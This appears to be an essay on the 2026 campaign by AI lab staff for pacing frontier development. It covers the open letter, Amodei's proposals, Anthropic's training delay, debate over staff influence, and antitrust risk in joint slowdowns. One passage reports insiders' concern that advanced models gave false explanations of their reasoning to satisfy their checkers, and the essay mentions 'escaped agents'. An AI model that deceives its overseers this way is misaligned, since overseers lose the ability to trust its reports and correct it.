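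The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch. A copy of that day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison, so about 86% had signed by the end of the first day. This suggests that the organisers gathered most of their support privately, as in the second half of the ten researchers' story, rather than waiting for each public signature to prompt the next. Anonymity must have helped the more cautious, though an anonymous signature does less to encourage the next person to sign.

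A small minority of staff signed the open letter. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes estimates, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory. But the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two years earlier, 13 people signed the letter that asked companies for a right to warn (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

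The next push began on 4 September, when the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws published a letter calling on the companies to work together to pace frontier development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Four days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. "It's what we've all been saying," one of his colleagues wrote in a group chat. Workers urged executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

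On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had begun as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who weren't resigning to ask themselves "how to use your leverage in staying". For most staff, that is a more practical question than whether to leave. There is little public evidence yet of what the coalition has achieved.

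On 12 September came Amodei's own essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
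3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting outsiders watch is different from slowing down, and that the steps that would slow things down depend on other people.

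### What the companies and governments did next

Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has also let some in. But thezvi thinks neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. At the end of September, the White House and six technology companies agreed to a voluntary accord that recommends similar checks. The United States also set up a line with China for reporting AI incidents.

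Competition continued, with Google releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and OpenAI releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. On 24 November Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff thought AI's power was outgrowing human control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One worry was that the most advanced models gave false explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people checking them.

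On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker, a weak source for details, adds that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold, and that any new model that advances the frontier must now wait 14 days before it may help with research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Congress had not done so by early December, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

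### How much of this did staff cause?

All these decisions came after staff had spoken, but the Hugging Face attack could have frightened staff and executives separately. Amodei says the attack and the faster progress of AI since about the summer convinced him, and he doesn't mention pressure from employees. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Coxon resigned only four days before the essay appeared, so he may have affected its timing but is unlikely to have changed Amodei's mind.

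The July statement had a clearer influence on what people proposed. Amodei signed it, linked to it and used its title for his plan, and the state legislators had already borrowed that title. Staff gave people a way to discuss slowing down without calling for a pause, which many executives would have rejected. This probably made some later decisions easier to announce, though that is different from changing a decision.

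Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. Training was due to start in November, so the company had probably decided on the delay before the report of 24 November. Employees may have pressed for it privately since September, but outsiders can't tell whether they did or whether it mattered. Anthropic had the largest share of signatories and later announced the clearest delay, while Google had a much smaller share and kept releasing models. But worried people may have joined Anthropic because it was already more cautious.

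The best evidence of staff influence is how politicians reacted. After the November report, Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, and Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the next year "absolutely indefensible" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*). They were plainly responding to the staff, since the public knew about those models' behaviour only because staff had described it. So far the politicians have produced statements and a bill, but no law.

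In 2026, no group of staff seems to have publicly threatened to stop work, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Staff have been using their reputation and knowledge, which can persuade people, but not the fact that they are hard to replace.

### Unelected and well paid

Nobody elected AI researchers to decide how fast the technology should develop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this complaint about Amodei, who proposed slowing the race while his company was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Staff are open to the same suspicion, because a slowdown that froze every company in its present position might suit those who own shares in the leader. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let them shut out competitors.

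The objection is much stronger against some demands than others. Anyone, elected or not, may refuse work they think is dangerous. Staff who ask a government to act leave the decision to people whom voters can remove. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported the July statement because he wants democratic processes rather than individual companies to set the pace. The 2023 letter is harder to defend because it moved power from a board with a public mission to a chief executive, and the signatories stood to profit.

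A financial interest is also less reason to doubt staff when their demand would cost them money. An engineer who asks her own company to delay a launch risks lowering the value of her shares. If she asks only for a rule that would hurt her competitors, others have good reason to check her argument more carefully.

### When a joint slowdown may be illegal

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a pact to train models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Sources told The New York Times that the companies feared this, and Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination would need government support. By November, lawyers were writing about how to reduce this legal risk, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

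*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from 2023, already had to consider antitrust law. Under the proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and all pause if one model failed. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. Even with that support, a pact between competitors could still break antitrust law, but a government could exempt the pact or require developers to pause.

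Staff have more freedom here than their employers. American courts generally don't treat a joint request to the government as an antitrust offence, even when competitors make it, so the July statement was fairly safe to sign. Employees can also ask their own company to slow down on its own. Passing messages between rival executives about when each will train its next model is riskier, and staff would need a lawyer's advice before trying it.

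### When the company agrees

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July statement almost immediately. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the statement required nothing of either company. Nate Soares of MIRI went through it clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He particularly disliked the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because it assumes AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. He also thought "emerging risks" could mean today's escaped agents to one reader and the end of humanity to another.

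The blogger thezvi agrees that the wording is vague but thinks it had to be, so that people who disagree about the danger, or about whether to slow down yet, could all sign. A blunter letter would have had fewer signatures and probably fewer famous ones. This is a fair defence of a first letter, but Szilard also weakened his petition to gain support, and doing so didn't help him.

A company's endorsement of a staff letter can still be useful afterwards, because the company will find it awkward to punish staff for repeating a point it has publicly agreed with, and staff can hold it to what it said. Access for evaluators would be a good subject for the next letter. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised it, staff can see whether evaluators are getting it, and an executive who signed the last letter would have to explain refusing to sign this one.
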